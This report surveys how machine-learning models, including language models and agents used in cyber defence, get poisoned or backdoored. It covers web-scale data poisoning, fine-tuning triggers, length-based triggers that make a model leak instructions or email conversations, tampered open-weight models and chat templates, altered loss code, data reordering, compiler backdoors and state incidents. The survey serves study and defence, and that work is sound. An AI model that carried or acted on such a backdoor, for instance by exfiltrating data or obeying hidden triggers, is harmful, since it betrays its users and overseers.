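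When the team poisoned the largest model with only 2,500 documents and used the rare-string trigger, the attack succeeded 1.4 per cent of the time. These documents were short, so together they contained about as much text as the 250 in the gibberish experiment. The figure comes from a single run, and the team did not test the more effective file-path trigger with fewer than about 500,000 documents. The team also trained every model on the same amount of text, so its results do not show whether a backdoor that produces a harmful command requires a fixed number of poisoned documents or a fixed share of the training data.

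Both experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, with at most 13 billion parameters in the gibberish tests and 4 billion in the agent tests. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, because attack success rose with model size in every set-up they tried, but three small models are limited evidence for that prediction.

### How poisoned text gets into the training data

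Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), described two ways to poison a dataset collected from the web. One works on datasets that are only lists of web addresses, from which each developer downloads the content separately. The lists stay the same for years while some of the domains on them expire, so an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new content at the old addresses. *LAION-400M* is one such dataset, with about 400 million images and captions. According to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats, an attacker could poison 0.01 per cent of it this way, or about 40,000 items, for roughly $60.

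The other method exploits the periodic snapshots of Wikipedia that developers often train on. The snapshot process visits articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out to the minute when it will reach a certain article and make a false edit just before. Even if an editor soon reverses the change, the false version stays in the snapshot. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text in this way.

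Wikipedia is now a tiny part of some training datasets. It supplies only 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open dataset, as Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They studied a different route, the comment sections of ordinary websites. Developers also filter web text heavily before training, so the team estimated how many comments would get through:

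- 3.4 per cent of 181,857 sampled pages had a comment section.
- 71.9 per cent of comments survived when software extracted the text from the page.
- 5.5 per cent of the remaining pages passed the filters for format, language and quality.

Multiplying these gives a 0.13 per cent chance that a poisoned comment aimed at a random page would end up in the training data. By that estimate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 comments into the dataset. But the estimate includes pages without comment sections, which an attacker can skip. On pages that have one, about 4 per cent of comments would end up in the dataset, so about 6,300 comments might be enough.

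The comparison with the 250-document experiment also understates the attacker's task because the comments were much shorter, averaging 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would have to post around 210,000 comments for about 8,400 to survive. A state with automated accounts could probably do that. Getting as many poisoned documents into the dataset as Hu and colleagues used would take over 12 million comments, even if short comments worked as well as their documents.

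Graf and colleagues simulated the comments instead of posting them, and used only one set of filters. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training, so they also tested whether this would remove the poison. The rewriting removed gibberish, but about two thirds of false claims survived. The 250-document attack might therefore fail against such a developer, while poison written as plausible prose would have a better chance.

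A poisoned document that gets into the training data may have little effect on the finished model. Graf and colleagues pretrained small models on text that favoured one company over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1 per cent of the tokens poisoned, a model with 1.3 billion parameters preferred the attacker's choice 19 percentage points more often than a clean one. After clean instruction training, the difference fell to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the bias, which is the opposite of what Hu and colleagues found for harmful commands. The two teams planted different behaviours in different ways, so it is unclear whether post-training would protect a large model used for security.

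### Poisoning the fine-tuning data

Poisoning a fine-tuning dataset takes fewer examples, but the attacker needs access to data that developers choose more carefully. Souly and colleagues suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply this data. A security company might also fine-tune on public malware reports, which an attacker could poison more easily.

Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an openly available model, to answer harmful requests only when they came with a trigger. They fitted this formula to the results:

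attack success rate = 0.86 × n^(−k), where k = 0.86^β

Here n is the total number of training examples and β is the number of poisoned ones. The formula gives a 50 per cent success rate with about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000, or about 20 among 100,000, so a dataset a hundred times larger requires only about three more poisoned examples. The team cautions that other formulas could also fit the results.

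The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour the attacker wants. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) found a threshold of about 50 for making a model agree to harmful requests. *SilentCall* (2026) tested backdoors that make an agent secretly use one of its tools, in 161 training runs on a model with 4 billion parameters. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and successful ones became common only from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the training data had no consistent effect on whether the backdoor worked. But the attacker also needed at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, or the agent tended to misbehave without the trigger.

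Clean data can even help the attacker. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports an experiment with a backdoor meant to make a model answer in German when the user gave a certain name. With 30,000 training examples, the backdoor worked best when 30 per cent were poisoned, succeeding 58.7 per cent of the time, and did not work at all when every example was poisoned. A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training on it alone could therefore miss the backdoor.

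In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026), from Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo, used the length of a text as the trigger. The attack relies on the fact that a language model has to keep track of each token's position. The researchers trained models to sort news articles by topic and added articles of a certain length with a false label to the training data. With 90 poisoned examples, the models gave the attacker's label to an average of 91 per cent of the articles that met the length condition. A clean model gives that label to about a quarter of articles, because it is the correct label for some of them.

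To check that the models had learned to respond to length, the team took short articles and changed only the position numbers. When the team tripled the spacing between these numbers, a backdoored model gave the attacker's label every time.

In another version, long inputs made a model reveal its operator's confidential instructions. The team set the threshold at 64 tokens, and the success rate rose from 15 per cent at 60 tokens to 100 per cent at 67. After the team fine-tuned this model on clean news articles, the backdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time, and the model sorted news almost as accurately as one never poisoned. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own clean data could therefore inherit a weakened backdoor.

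The team also built a backdoor that users trigger by accident. Once a conversation passed about 700 tokens, the model tried to email it to the attacker in roughly three quarters of 32 trials. An agent investigating an intrusion could easily reach that length, but the attack works only if the agent can send email without a person's approval.

If an attacker sabotaged an alert sorter using a minimum length as the trigger, the model would misjudge every long alert, and analysts might notice the pattern. The attacker could choose one exact length instead, but ordinary data can weaken that trigger. When the team added 100 correctly labelled articles that met the trigger condition, the success rate fell to 78 per cent for an exact length, compared with 95 per cent for a minimum length. Combining length with a particular word was more selective but required carefully chosen training examples.

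Three existing defences did poorly. One removes unusual words from the input, but the attack still succeeded at least 90 per cent of the time because its trigger was the input's length rather than a word. A scanner that looks for suspicious outputs found nothing. The third adds random text to the input and checks whether the answer changes, which exposed the backdoor only when the added text made the input long enough to trigger it. A defender who suspected a length trigger could test for it by varying the length of the input.

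### Models that write vulnerable code

An attacker can also target code models, because developers often train them on code from public platforms such as GitHub, where anyone can publish. *Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025) adds that an attacker can promote a poisoned project so that developers are more likely to collect it.

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (2025) states that a poisoning rate of 3 to 6 per cent can be enough to plant a backdoor in a code model. In a fine-tuning set of 10,000 examples, that would be 300 to 600 poisoned examples. A pretraining dataset would need an enormous amount of poisoned code, unless the number of examples required stays constant there too.

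Two published methods, TrojanPuzzle and CodeBreaker, train a model to write vulnerable code. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) used them to plant three vulnerabilities, in code that builds web pages, sends web requests and opens network connections. To create a backdoor, an attacker puts pairs of good and bad samples in the training data, so that the model learns to write the bad version when the trigger is present. The trigger can be as ordinary as a comment in the code. An attacker can also leave out the trigger and train the model to write the flaw in every task of a certain kind. This reaches more victims but gives testers more chances to notice the flaw.

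The attack then works only if the programmer accepts the flawed code. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) reports that many participants in its user study accepted vulnerable code from a model, as had participants in an earlier study. But it considers poisoning a poor method, because developers can clean their data and the attacker cannot change the behaviour after training, so it proposes an attack through the user's browser or account instead. The results of Hu and colleagues weaken both objections, because their most effective documents were ordinary prose with little for a filter to recognise, and their attacker could update the script that the agent downloads.

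A vulnerability is better suited to espionage than gibberish or a suspicious command, because it looks like a programmer's mistake. But the attacker has to find out which organisations are running the code before exploiting the flaw, and ordinary code-checking tools may catch a flaw of a fixed, well-known type. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned pretraining text could teach a coding agent to write subtler flaws adapted to each project.

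## How can a backdoor enter through a shared model, a software package or the training run?

Poisoned data has to get past whoever collects, labels and filters it. An attacker can avoid this by tampering with another part of the training pipeline. Few developers build the whole pipeline themselves. They may start from a model that someone else has trained, process their data with free software packages, rent computers for the training run, and turn the finished model into a program with another company's compiler.

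| Point of entry | Access the attacker needs | What a backdoor there could reach |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | An account on a model-sharing site, or control over a model that people already trust | Models that developers build on it |
| Training contractor | The contract itself, or a person inside the contractor | The customer's product |
| Training code | The ability to change a package that developers use | Models that developers train with the altered version |
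| Storage and data loading | Control over the software or disk that delivers the data | Models that train on that system |
| Compiler | Control over the compiler, or a contribution that its maintainers accept | Models that pass through the altered version |
| Finished model | The ability to replace the file before release | Customers who install that release |

### How a model inherits a backdoor

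A neural network processes its input in layers. In an image classifier, the early layers pick out general patterns such as edges and shapes, and the last layers turn these into an answer. In transfer learning, a developer adapts a network trained for one task to perform another. The developer often keeps the early layers and retrains only the last few, which takes far less data and computing time than training a network from scratch.

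Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that the developer can inherit a backdoor this way. They first trained a network to recognise American road signs, adding falsely labelled pictures of signs with a small sticker to its training data. The network then misclassified more than 90 per cent of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on ordinary signs was within three percentage points of a clean network's. When they put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign, the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence.

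The team then acted as a user who downloads a backdoored network and adapts it to Swedish signs. They kept the early layers and retrained the last three on clean Swedish pictures.

| Network for Swedish signs | Accuracy on ordinary signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Built on a clean American network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Built on a backdoored one | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Built on a backdoored one with a strengthened trigger | 68.3% | 45.1% |

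The backdoor survived but became much weaker. In an American network that the team had trained to give random wrong answers, the trigger had cut accuracy to 1.3 per cent. To strengthen the backdoor, the attacker multiplied by 20 the weights leading into the neurons that respond to the trigger. This also made the new network less accurate on ordinary signs, which a careful user might notice. The 25 per cent drop in accuracy reported in the paper's abstract compares the network with the strengthened backdoor to the clean network, both tested on signs with the trigger.

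The way networks learn helps to explain both the survival and the weakening. In basic training, the change to the connection between two neurons is

change = −η × (error signal at the second neuron) × (activity of the first neuron)

where η is a small constant. Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the early layers that were active only when the trigger was present. Clean pictures leave these neurons silent, so their activity is close to zero and training hardly changes the connections that lead out of them. But the user had replaced the last three layers with new ones that started from random values. The trigger neurons still fired, but their signal no longer led to a particular answer and only disturbed the result. For a malware classifier with two classes, a disturbance could be enough, because the only wrong answer for a malicious file is "benign".

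Developers usually fine-tune a language model without replacing its layers, so more of a backdoor can remain. Results vary widely, as clean fine-tuning only weakened the length-triggered backdoor of Wen and colleagues, while Souly and colleagues almost eliminated theirs by training on the opposite behaviour. Attackers can also design a backdoor to survive fine-tuning whatever task the user trains the model for, and *Patronus* (2025) deals with backdoors of this kind in language models.

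A single backdoored model could spread widely because developers tend to start from the same few. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues note that most transfer learning uses standard public models, such as those that come with popular software packages. In 2017, Gu and colleagues examined how people obtained such models from the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular collection. For 22 entries, the site gave no digital fingerprint for checking the download. One popular model did not match its fingerprint, and none of the 24 comments on it mentioned this. The team suspected that the model's maker had forgotten to update the fingerprint, but users would probably have overlooked a malicious change too.

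### Cheap backdoors in open-weight models

Many companies now publish the parameters, or weights, of their language models. Anyone can modify these open-weight models and upload the result, and several people have shown that adding a backdoor takes little work.

Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes an altered version of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The altered model behaves normally until a user asks it to "summarize today's meetings". It then outputs instructions for the surrounding software to collect passwords and the session record and send them to an outside address. The trigger is an ordinary office request, so the attacker doesn't have to enter it.

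The company Origin did something similar with a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters and about 200 artificial training examples. Half of the examples were ordinary conversations about pharmaceuticals, and the other half contained a trigger such as a compound's code or the word "confidential". Origin's researcher chose a small model so that training would take no more than a few minutes on a desktop computer.

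In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, a programmer known as sshh12 made slight changes to a larger model, which has 7 billion parameters and writes code, altering only its first layer. Every later layer works with the first layer's output, so a small change there can influence everything the model writes. sshh12 also plotted the differences between an original and a backdoored model to show that a person cannot tell from the numbers what the changes do.

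An attacker may not need to train the model at all. In *Compiling Activation Steering into Weights via Null-Space Constraints for Stealthy Backdoors* (2026), the attacker calculates a change δ and adds it to the existing weights θ:

θ* = θ + δ

An attacker can plant a backdoor by editing a model's weights, which requires write access to them before deployment and a few samples from public datasets. The edit is meant to make the model answer harmful requests when the trigger is present and otherwise behave as before. A defender who has a trusted copy of the original can subtract one set of weights from the other, and *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports that some edits of this type remained visible in such a comparison in its tests. But if the original publisher planted the backdoor, the defender has no clean copy.

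These demonstrations show that backdoors are easy to make, but they do not show that a well-guarded organisation would install one. The attacker still has to get the defender to choose the model. Uploading a copy under a familiar-looking name might fool a careless developer, but a security agency is more likely to download from the original publisher. The attacker would then have to break into the publisher, recruit someone there, or be the publisher. Vaughan (2026) points out that a backdoored model can also come from inside the organisation, through its own model registry or a file from a colleague.

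Some security vendors let customers choose the model. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* explains that customers can run the company's security platform on their own premises with any model they like. The company therefore has to consider backdoors in models it did not select.

### Malware in a model file

A model file can also contain ordinary malware. Many developers have saved models in pickle, a file format from the Python programming language that can store instructions as well as data. The computer carries out those instructions when someone opens the file. *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) cites malicious pickle files that security researchers found on public model-sharing sites.

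Malware in a model file runs as soon as the file loads, even if nobody uses the model. It can do whatever the user's account allows, such as copying files or installing other programs. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers and acts only through the model's output. In a malware classifier, it can only produce a wrong verdict, but in an agent that can run commands, it can make the agent run harmful ones.

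A file can pass every malware scan and still contain a backdoored model. Scanners can look for suspicious instructions in pickle files, and the newer SafeTensors format stores numbers without any instructions. But *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* notes that SafeTensors does nothing about malicious behaviour in the model itself.

Other parts of the download can also carry a backdoor. A language model usually comes with a chat template, a short program that runs every time someone uses the model and arranges the user's messages in the form the model expects. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack that changes only this template, so the attacker doesn't need to train anything or alter the weights. The altered templates passed the automated security scans of Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open-weight models. But unlike weights, a template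 is readable text, and a developer can replace it with a clean one.

Malware on a computer that trains models may also be able to introduce a backdoor by changing the data, code or weights. Datasets can carry such malware too. In July 2026, a malicious dataset made Hugging Face's own systems run an attacker's code, according to a company statement quoted by Willison.

### Altered training code

During training, software compares the model's answers with the correct ones and calculates a loss, a number that rises as the errors get worse. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, 2020) showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor by altering only the code that calculates the loss.

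The altered code copies some of the training samples it receives, adds the trigger to the copies and gives them the label the attacker wants. It runs the model on them, measures how far the answers are from that label, and mixes the result into the loss:

total loss = α₀ × (loss on the real task) + α₁ × (loss on the backdoor)

The rest of the training software works as usual, and as it reduces the total, the model learns both the real task and the backdoor. The poisoned samples exist only in the computer's memory during training, so a developer who inspects the dataset will find nothing wrong with it.

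Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov call the attack blind because the attacker never sees the training data, the training run or the finished model. But the attacker has to know the task, the general kind of data and which types of model the developer might use.

Because the attacker cannot test the result, choosing the weights α₀ and α₁ is difficult. If α₁ is too small, the model won't learn the backdoor, and if it is too large, the model will do badly at its real task. The code therefore calculates the weights during training. For each loss it works out the gradient, a list of numbers that describes how the loss changes with each parameter. It then chooses the weights that minimise

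‖α₀g₀ + α₁g₁‖², where α₀ + α₁ = 1 and neither is negative.

g₀ and g₁ are the gradients for the real task and the backdoor. Suppose they are at right angles, with lengths of 1 and 3. With equal weights, a small training step would reduce the backdoor loss nine times as much as the real-task loss. The formula instead gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so both losses fall at the same rate.

The pair tested this on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. The backdoored model labelled pictures containing a certain nine-pixel pattern as "hen" 99 per cent of the time, and its accuracy on ordinary pictures stayed at 65.3 per cent. When they fine-tuned an existing model with the altered code, a single pixel was enough to trigger the backdoor.

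They also backdoored a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. It rated 98 per cent of reviews containing the name "Ed Wood" as positive, whoever had written them, while its accuracy on ordinary reviews fell only from 91.4 to 91.3 per cent. In principle, an attacker could backdoor a model that sorts security alerts in the same way, so that it rates alerts naming a certain program as harmless.

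This attack avoids two obstacles that face someone who uploads poisoned files. The code assigns its own labels, so the attacker doesn't depend on antivirus products for them. The code also plants the backdoor again every time the developer uses it, so retraining doesn't weaken the backdoor.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov did not test malware classifiers. To attack a classifier that works on features, the attacker would still have to build a working program with the trigger's values, a problem Severi and colleagues also faced.

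*Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a research review, describes tampering with shared code as the attack with the widest range of victims. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov reported that in 2020, three of the most popular code collections for training models tested only whether the loss had the right shape (its arrangement of numbers), not whether its value was correct. Developers had thousands of their own versions of these collections, often with unclear review procedures.

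In practice the attack would reach fewer victims than the number of downloads suggests. Code that adds a pattern of pixels to photographs is useless against a model that processes network records, so the attacker has to write it for a particular kind of victim. The code also slows training and uses more memory, although the attacker can limit this by interfering with only some of the data. Anyone can read the source code of an open package, unlike a backdoor in a model's weights, so a reviewer who understood the change could expose the attack.

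### The order of the training data

Neural networks usually learn through stochastic gradient descent (SGD), in which the training software adjusts the parameters after each small batch of data. SGD assumes that the batches come in random order. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) asked what happens if an attacker chooses the order.

A simple case with two batches, A and B, shows why order matters. If A comes first, the parameters after both steps are approximately

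θ₁ − η(g_A + g_B) + η²H_B g_A

where θ₁ is the starting point, g_A and g_B are the gradients for the two batches at that point, and H_B describes how B's gradient changes as the parameters move. If B comes first, the last term becomes η²H_A g_B, while the rest stays the same. The difference is tiny for two batches, but an attacker can make it add up over thousands.

The attacker needs to control something that delivers the data to the model, such as the operating system, the disk, the storage network or the code that picks random samples. The attacker doesn't need to see the model, because they can train a substitute on the same data as it passes through and use the substitute to choose the order in which the model receives the data.

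On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a normally trained model was 90.5 per cent accurate. Accuracy fell to 78 to 80 per cent when the attacker changed only the order of the batches, and to little better than guessing when the attacker also moved pictures between batches. A model that sorted news articles was less vulnerable. Changing the order of the batches hardly affected it, but moving articles between them reduced its accuracy from 90.9 to as little as 56.5 per cent.

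A developer would notice such a failure before deploying the model, so this form of the attack mainly wastes the developer's time and computing power, though it could delay an update. In one test, the attacker interfered during only one pass through the data, and the model was still about three percentage points less accurate 90 passes later.

A backdoor takes more than a new order. The attacker works out what gradient a batch of pictures with the trigger would produce, then looks for genuine pictures that produce nearly the same one:

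minimise ‖gradient of genuine pictures − gradient of pictures with the trigger‖

The model trains only on real pictures with correct labels, but its parameters change much as if it had trained on poisoned ones. To cause this, the attacker has to choose which pictures the model receives and may repeat some.

Success depended heavily on the trigger. A flag-like pattern over the picture worked 69 to 91 per cent of the time when the attacker could see the model, and 49 to 68 per cent when the attacker could not. A trigger of nine white lines worked 22 to 34 per cent of the time with sight of the model and 16 to 18 per cent without it, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Both triggers changed 30 per cent of the picture. Ordinary poisoning with false labels succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time.

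Anyone who can alter the training code would therefore do better to change the loss. Reordering the data is useful to an attacker who controls only its storage or delivery, and the developer may have no record of anything unusual. The attack also depends on SGD, so it does not directly apply to models such as LightGBM, which normally use the whole training set to build each decision tree.

### The compiler

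Before a model runs on a customer's computer or phone, a compiler often translates it into instructions for that device's processor. In *ImpNet*, Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) altered TVM, a widely used compiler for neural networks, so that it added a backdoor during this step.

The altered compiler inserts a small piece of code that checks the input for the trigger and, if the trigger is present, replaces the model's answer with the attacker's. In tests on image and text models, the backdoor worked every time and did not change accuracy on ordinary inputs. This is because the backdoor is a conventional "if" instruction, so the model doesn't have to learn anything.

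Inspecting the training data, training code and weights won't reveal the backdoor, because it doesn't exist until the developer compiles the model. Retraining doesn't help if the new version goes through the same compiler.

In the text version, the trigger is the spacing between repetitions of a word such as "and". In the team's example, a model that detects harmful content passed a threatening message because its seven gaps between "and"s matched the chosen sequence. With gaps of up to nine words, there are

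9⁷ = 4,782,969

possible sequences. The chosen one did not occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so a tester would almost certainly not come across it by accident. Clifford and colleagues also call the backdoor undetectable from the outside, but that is too strong for this version. A defender who knew the type of trigger, the number of gaps and the maximum gap could try 1,000 sequences per second and finish in about 80 minutes. The image version has 2³⁰⁰ possible triggers, far too many to try.

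A malware classifier that reads a program's raw bytes could carry a similar trigger. One that reads features would need a trigger that changes them in a recognisable way.

Clifford and colleagues describe three ways to carry out the attack. The attacker can publish a compiled model, which affects anyone who downloads it. The attacker can also distribute an altered compiler or run an online compilation service, which affects anyone who uses it. Or the attacker can contribute code to a legitimate compiler, for example to support a new type of processor, and hide the backdoor in that code. The success of this last approach depends on how carefully the maintainers check contributions. A backdoor in code for one type of processor would affect only models compiled for it, but an attacker who knows what hardware a target uses might prefer this.

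The backdoor is hard to find in the finished program. In one compiled language model, it added about 600 lines to a section of 12,000. Clifford and colleagues think that detecting it is impractical for anyone who doesn't know exactly what to look for.

They also list a related attack that exploits rounding. Developers often round a model's parameters to fewer digits so that it runs faster on small devices. In research by Ma and colleagues, a backdoor stays inactive in the full model and becomes active only after this rounding, so a developer who tests only the full version would miss it.

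### Stolen passwords, packages and insiders

All these attacks assume that the attacker can already change something in the pipeline. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) collects cases from ordinary software that show how attackers get this access.

In 2018, an attacker stole the password of the developer of SSH Decorator, a Python package for secure connections, and changed the package to send users' secret keys to the attacker. The developer of Event-Stream, a package with two million downloads a week, grew tired of maintaining it and handed it to a volunteer, who promptly added code to steal Bitcoin. Other attackers give a malicious package a name that resembles a popular one and wait for users to mistype the popular one. Lohn cites at least 40 such packages on PyPI, the main site for Python software, between 2017 and 2020. One person got more than half a million downloads this way.

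Machine-learning packages offer attackers a similar reach. TensorFlow, a collection of tools for building neural networks, had about four million downloads from PyPI in the month before Lohn counted them in March 2021. Automated systems download the same package repeatedly, so a compromised version would not reach four million separate victims. TensorFlow also relies on other packages, such as NumPy, which handles calculations with large tables of numbers. An attacker who changes one of those packages could reach TensorFlow's users without changing TensorFlow itself.

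A company that trains a model for a customer can plant a backdoor without having to break in. It can add poisoned data, change the training settings or set the weights by hand. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, the customer tests only the model's accuracy, using its own data, which would not expose a backdoor. An intelligence service could set up such a company, buy one or recruit one of its employees.

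Insiders at the vendor can tamper with different things depending on their jobs. An engineer may be able to change the loss calculation, an administrator can control the storage, and whoever prepares a release can swap the finished file. Lohn gives the example of a data collector who works for a foreign intelligence agency and changes labels. Such a person would also know which features the model uses and how the company tests it. Outsiders in the malware experiments had to guess or assume these details. But an insider leaves a record under their own name, and colleagues may review their changes.

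Many people hold comparable positions in open-source projects. Lohn found that almost a thousand people had contributed to Hugging Face's language software, and concluded that a developer could hardly find out who had shaped every component of a system.

### Why a break-in does not prove that a model was altered

Someone who gets into a package or a training system may have no interest in the model. The SSH Decorator attacker wanted keys, and the new maintainer of Event-Stream wanted Bitcoin. A spy might copy the weights to practise evading the model, without changing anything.

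An intruder with a stolen password also has several steps left. The password may give access to a public code repository but not to the computers that train the model. The code the intruder alters has to run during the training of a version that the vendor releases, that version has to pass the vendor's tests, and the target has to install it.

To show that someone altered a model, investigators need more specific evidence, such as a malicious change in the training code and records of a training run that used it, or weights that differ from a trusted copy without an innocent explanation. They usually can't settle the matter by retraining the model and comparing the results. As Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov note, randomness in the hardware and operating system partly determines the outcome of training on graphics processors, so two runs that nobody tampered with can produce different weights.

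A model can contain a backdoor even when the system used to train it is clean. An intruder could alter the training code, wait for the run to finish and then restore the original. The code would pass a later inspection, but the backdoor would remain in the model's weights. Unless the vendor had recorded which code, data and compiler it used for each release, investigators might be unable to tell whether the intruder had changed the model.

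## Has any state done this?

As of late November 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of a state poisoning or backdooring a machine-learning cyber defence. To confirm one, investigators would need evidence that someone deliberately tampered with the training data, code or weights of a model used in a cyber defence, that this changed the model's verdicts, and that a state was responsible. Several incidents meet some of these conditions.

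| Incident | Tampering | Effect on a cyber defence | Who was responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| False malware samples, mainly 2009–2013 | Former employees allege it, the company denies it | Rivals' products reportedly disabled clean files | Kaspersky Lab, according to the allegation |
| Bad files on VirusTotal, 2012 | Kaspersky Lab reports it as a victim | False alarms at several vendors | Unknown |
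| Altered ransomware on VirusTotal, 2020 | Someone altered the files, for unknown reasons | Vendors labelled broken files as ransomware | Unknown |
| Theft from research institutions, 2023–2025 | None reported | None reported | A group linked to China |
| Pravda websites | Mass publication of propaganda, with an unclear effect on training | None reported | A network linked to Russia |
| SolarWinds, 2019–2020 | Altered software, but no model | Gave intruders a way into customers' networks | Russian intelligence, according to the US government |
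| AI software packages, 2026 | Altered software, but no model | None reported | No state named |
| Flawed code from DeepSeek, 2025 | Unproven | None reported | Unproven |

### False samples on VirusTotal

The attack Kaspersky is accused of closely resembles the forged-label experiments. Two anonymous former employees told Reuters that the company had tricked competitors' products into flagging harmless files (Menn, 2015, *Russian antivirus firm faked malware to harm rivals*). Its engineers allegedly took an important program found on many PCs, inserted malicious code and sent the result anonymously to VirusTotal. Competitors' products would flag the altered file and, if it was similar enough to the original, might flag the original too.

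The alleged targets included Microsoft, AVG and Avast, and some of their products reportedly deleted or disabled important files on customers' computers. The former employees said the activity peaked between 2009 and 2013, according to Dark Reading's *Reuters: Kaspersky Denies Sabotaging Competitors' AV* (2015). They also said Eugene Kaspersky, the company's co-founder, ordered some of the attacks, partly to retaliate against smaller rivals he thought were copying his software.

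Kaspersky Lab (2015) denied that it had ever run such a campaign. It acknowledged a 2010 experiment in which it uploaded 20 harmless files to VirusTotal, and it later published what it had done. The Reuters account, quoted by KrebsOnSecurity (2015), mentions only ten files, which Kaspersky had flagged to VirusTotal as malicious. Within a week and a half, as many as 14 security companies had declared all ten dangerous. The two counts are compatible if Kaspersky falsely flagged only half of its 20 files.

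Dr.Web, Kaspersky's main competitor in Russia, got a similar result. Its chief executive, Boris Sharov, told KrebsOnSecurity that the company had sent two slightly modified clean files to antivirus testers and explained that they were harmless. Seven products flagged them anyway, and a week later half of the products did. Dr.Web had never flagged them.

Sharov doubted that Kaspersky had attacked its rivals. He argued that the trick works only on companies that copy other vendors' verdicts without analysing the files themselves. But even if the victims were at fault for doing so, someone could still have attacked them, and his own test suggests that many companies were vulnerable.

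The two experiments show that one false verdict can spread to many vendors. A model trained on their combined verdicts would learn a single mistake that looked like broad agreement. EMBER2024's rule about business ties would not exclude products that copy each other without having such ties. The secret campaign is still an allegation from two anonymous people, who described a commercial feud, not an operation for the Russian government.

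Someone else may have carried out a real attack of this kind. Kaspersky Lab says that in 2012 an unknown source uploaded bad files to VirusTotal, which caused false alarms at several companies, including Kaspersky. Leading antivirus vendors met privately in Berlin in October 2013 to compare what they knew and discuss the motive. According to Kaspersky, it was still unclear in 2015 who was responsible. Kaspersky gave this account while defending itself, but the competitors at the meeting could have contradicted it.

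A later case appears in *ATLAS* (2020), a public database of attacks on AI systems kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. *ATLAS* separates real incidents from researchers' exercises, and classes "VirusTotal Poisoning" as an incident. Researchers at the security company McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family and found that someone had submitted many samples to a virus-sharing platform within a short time. The samples all had the same compile time, and their code was between 74 and 98 per cent similar. Someone had made them from a single file with metame, a tool that rewrites a program's instructions.

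An early write-up of the case, *added VirusTotal case-study*, credits Christiaan Beek's team at McAfee. It states that several vendors classified the files as ransomware even though most of the files would not run, and that the files poisoned the data from which models learn to recognise the ransomware family. MITRE's summary does not identify a model trained on the files or report a change in any model's verdicts.

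This would have brought a state little obvious benefit. A broken copy of ransomware still contains much of its code, and Košťál and Jureček found that correctly labelled variants can help a model to recognise disguised malware. The files could have done some harm if a model had learned to treat their shared compile time as a sign of ransomware, as it might then have flagged harmless programs with the same compile time. MITRE lists the person responsible as unknown, and they may only have been trying out the tool.

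The same database has a much clearer case of outsiders changing a model through its training data, though it involved neither a state nor a cyber defence. In 2016, users of the forum 4chan sent abusive messages to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Tay began to repeat the abuse to other users, and Microsoft withdrew it within 24 hours. The attackers wanted everyone to see the result, so they did not need the secrecy that a backdoor requires.

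### Espionage, propaganda and software sabotage by states

States have stolen AI research, published enormous amounts of text and tampered with a supplier's software. Each of these could be part of an attack on a model's training.

Google security researchers Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026) documented the theft in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*. In September 2023, a group they call UNC6508, which they link to China, broke into a server at a North American medical research institution. The server ran REDCap, software that medical researchers use to build databases and surveys. Three months later, the group installed malware that recorded users' passwords.

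After more than a year, the group used stolen passwords to enter an administrator's account and create a rule in the institution's email system. The rule secretly copied messages to a Gmail account if they contained certain addresses or certain words about military strategy, AI, uncrewed vehicles, offensive cyber programmes or medical research. The activity continued until at least November 2025, and Google found the same malware at several organisations in the United States and Canada.

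According to a later Google report, dated 8 September 2026 and described in Infosecurity Magazine (2026), the group specifically targets proprietary AI research at academic, medical and military institutions. In Whitsell and colleagues' account, AI is one subject among many, so AI may have been less central than the September description suggests.

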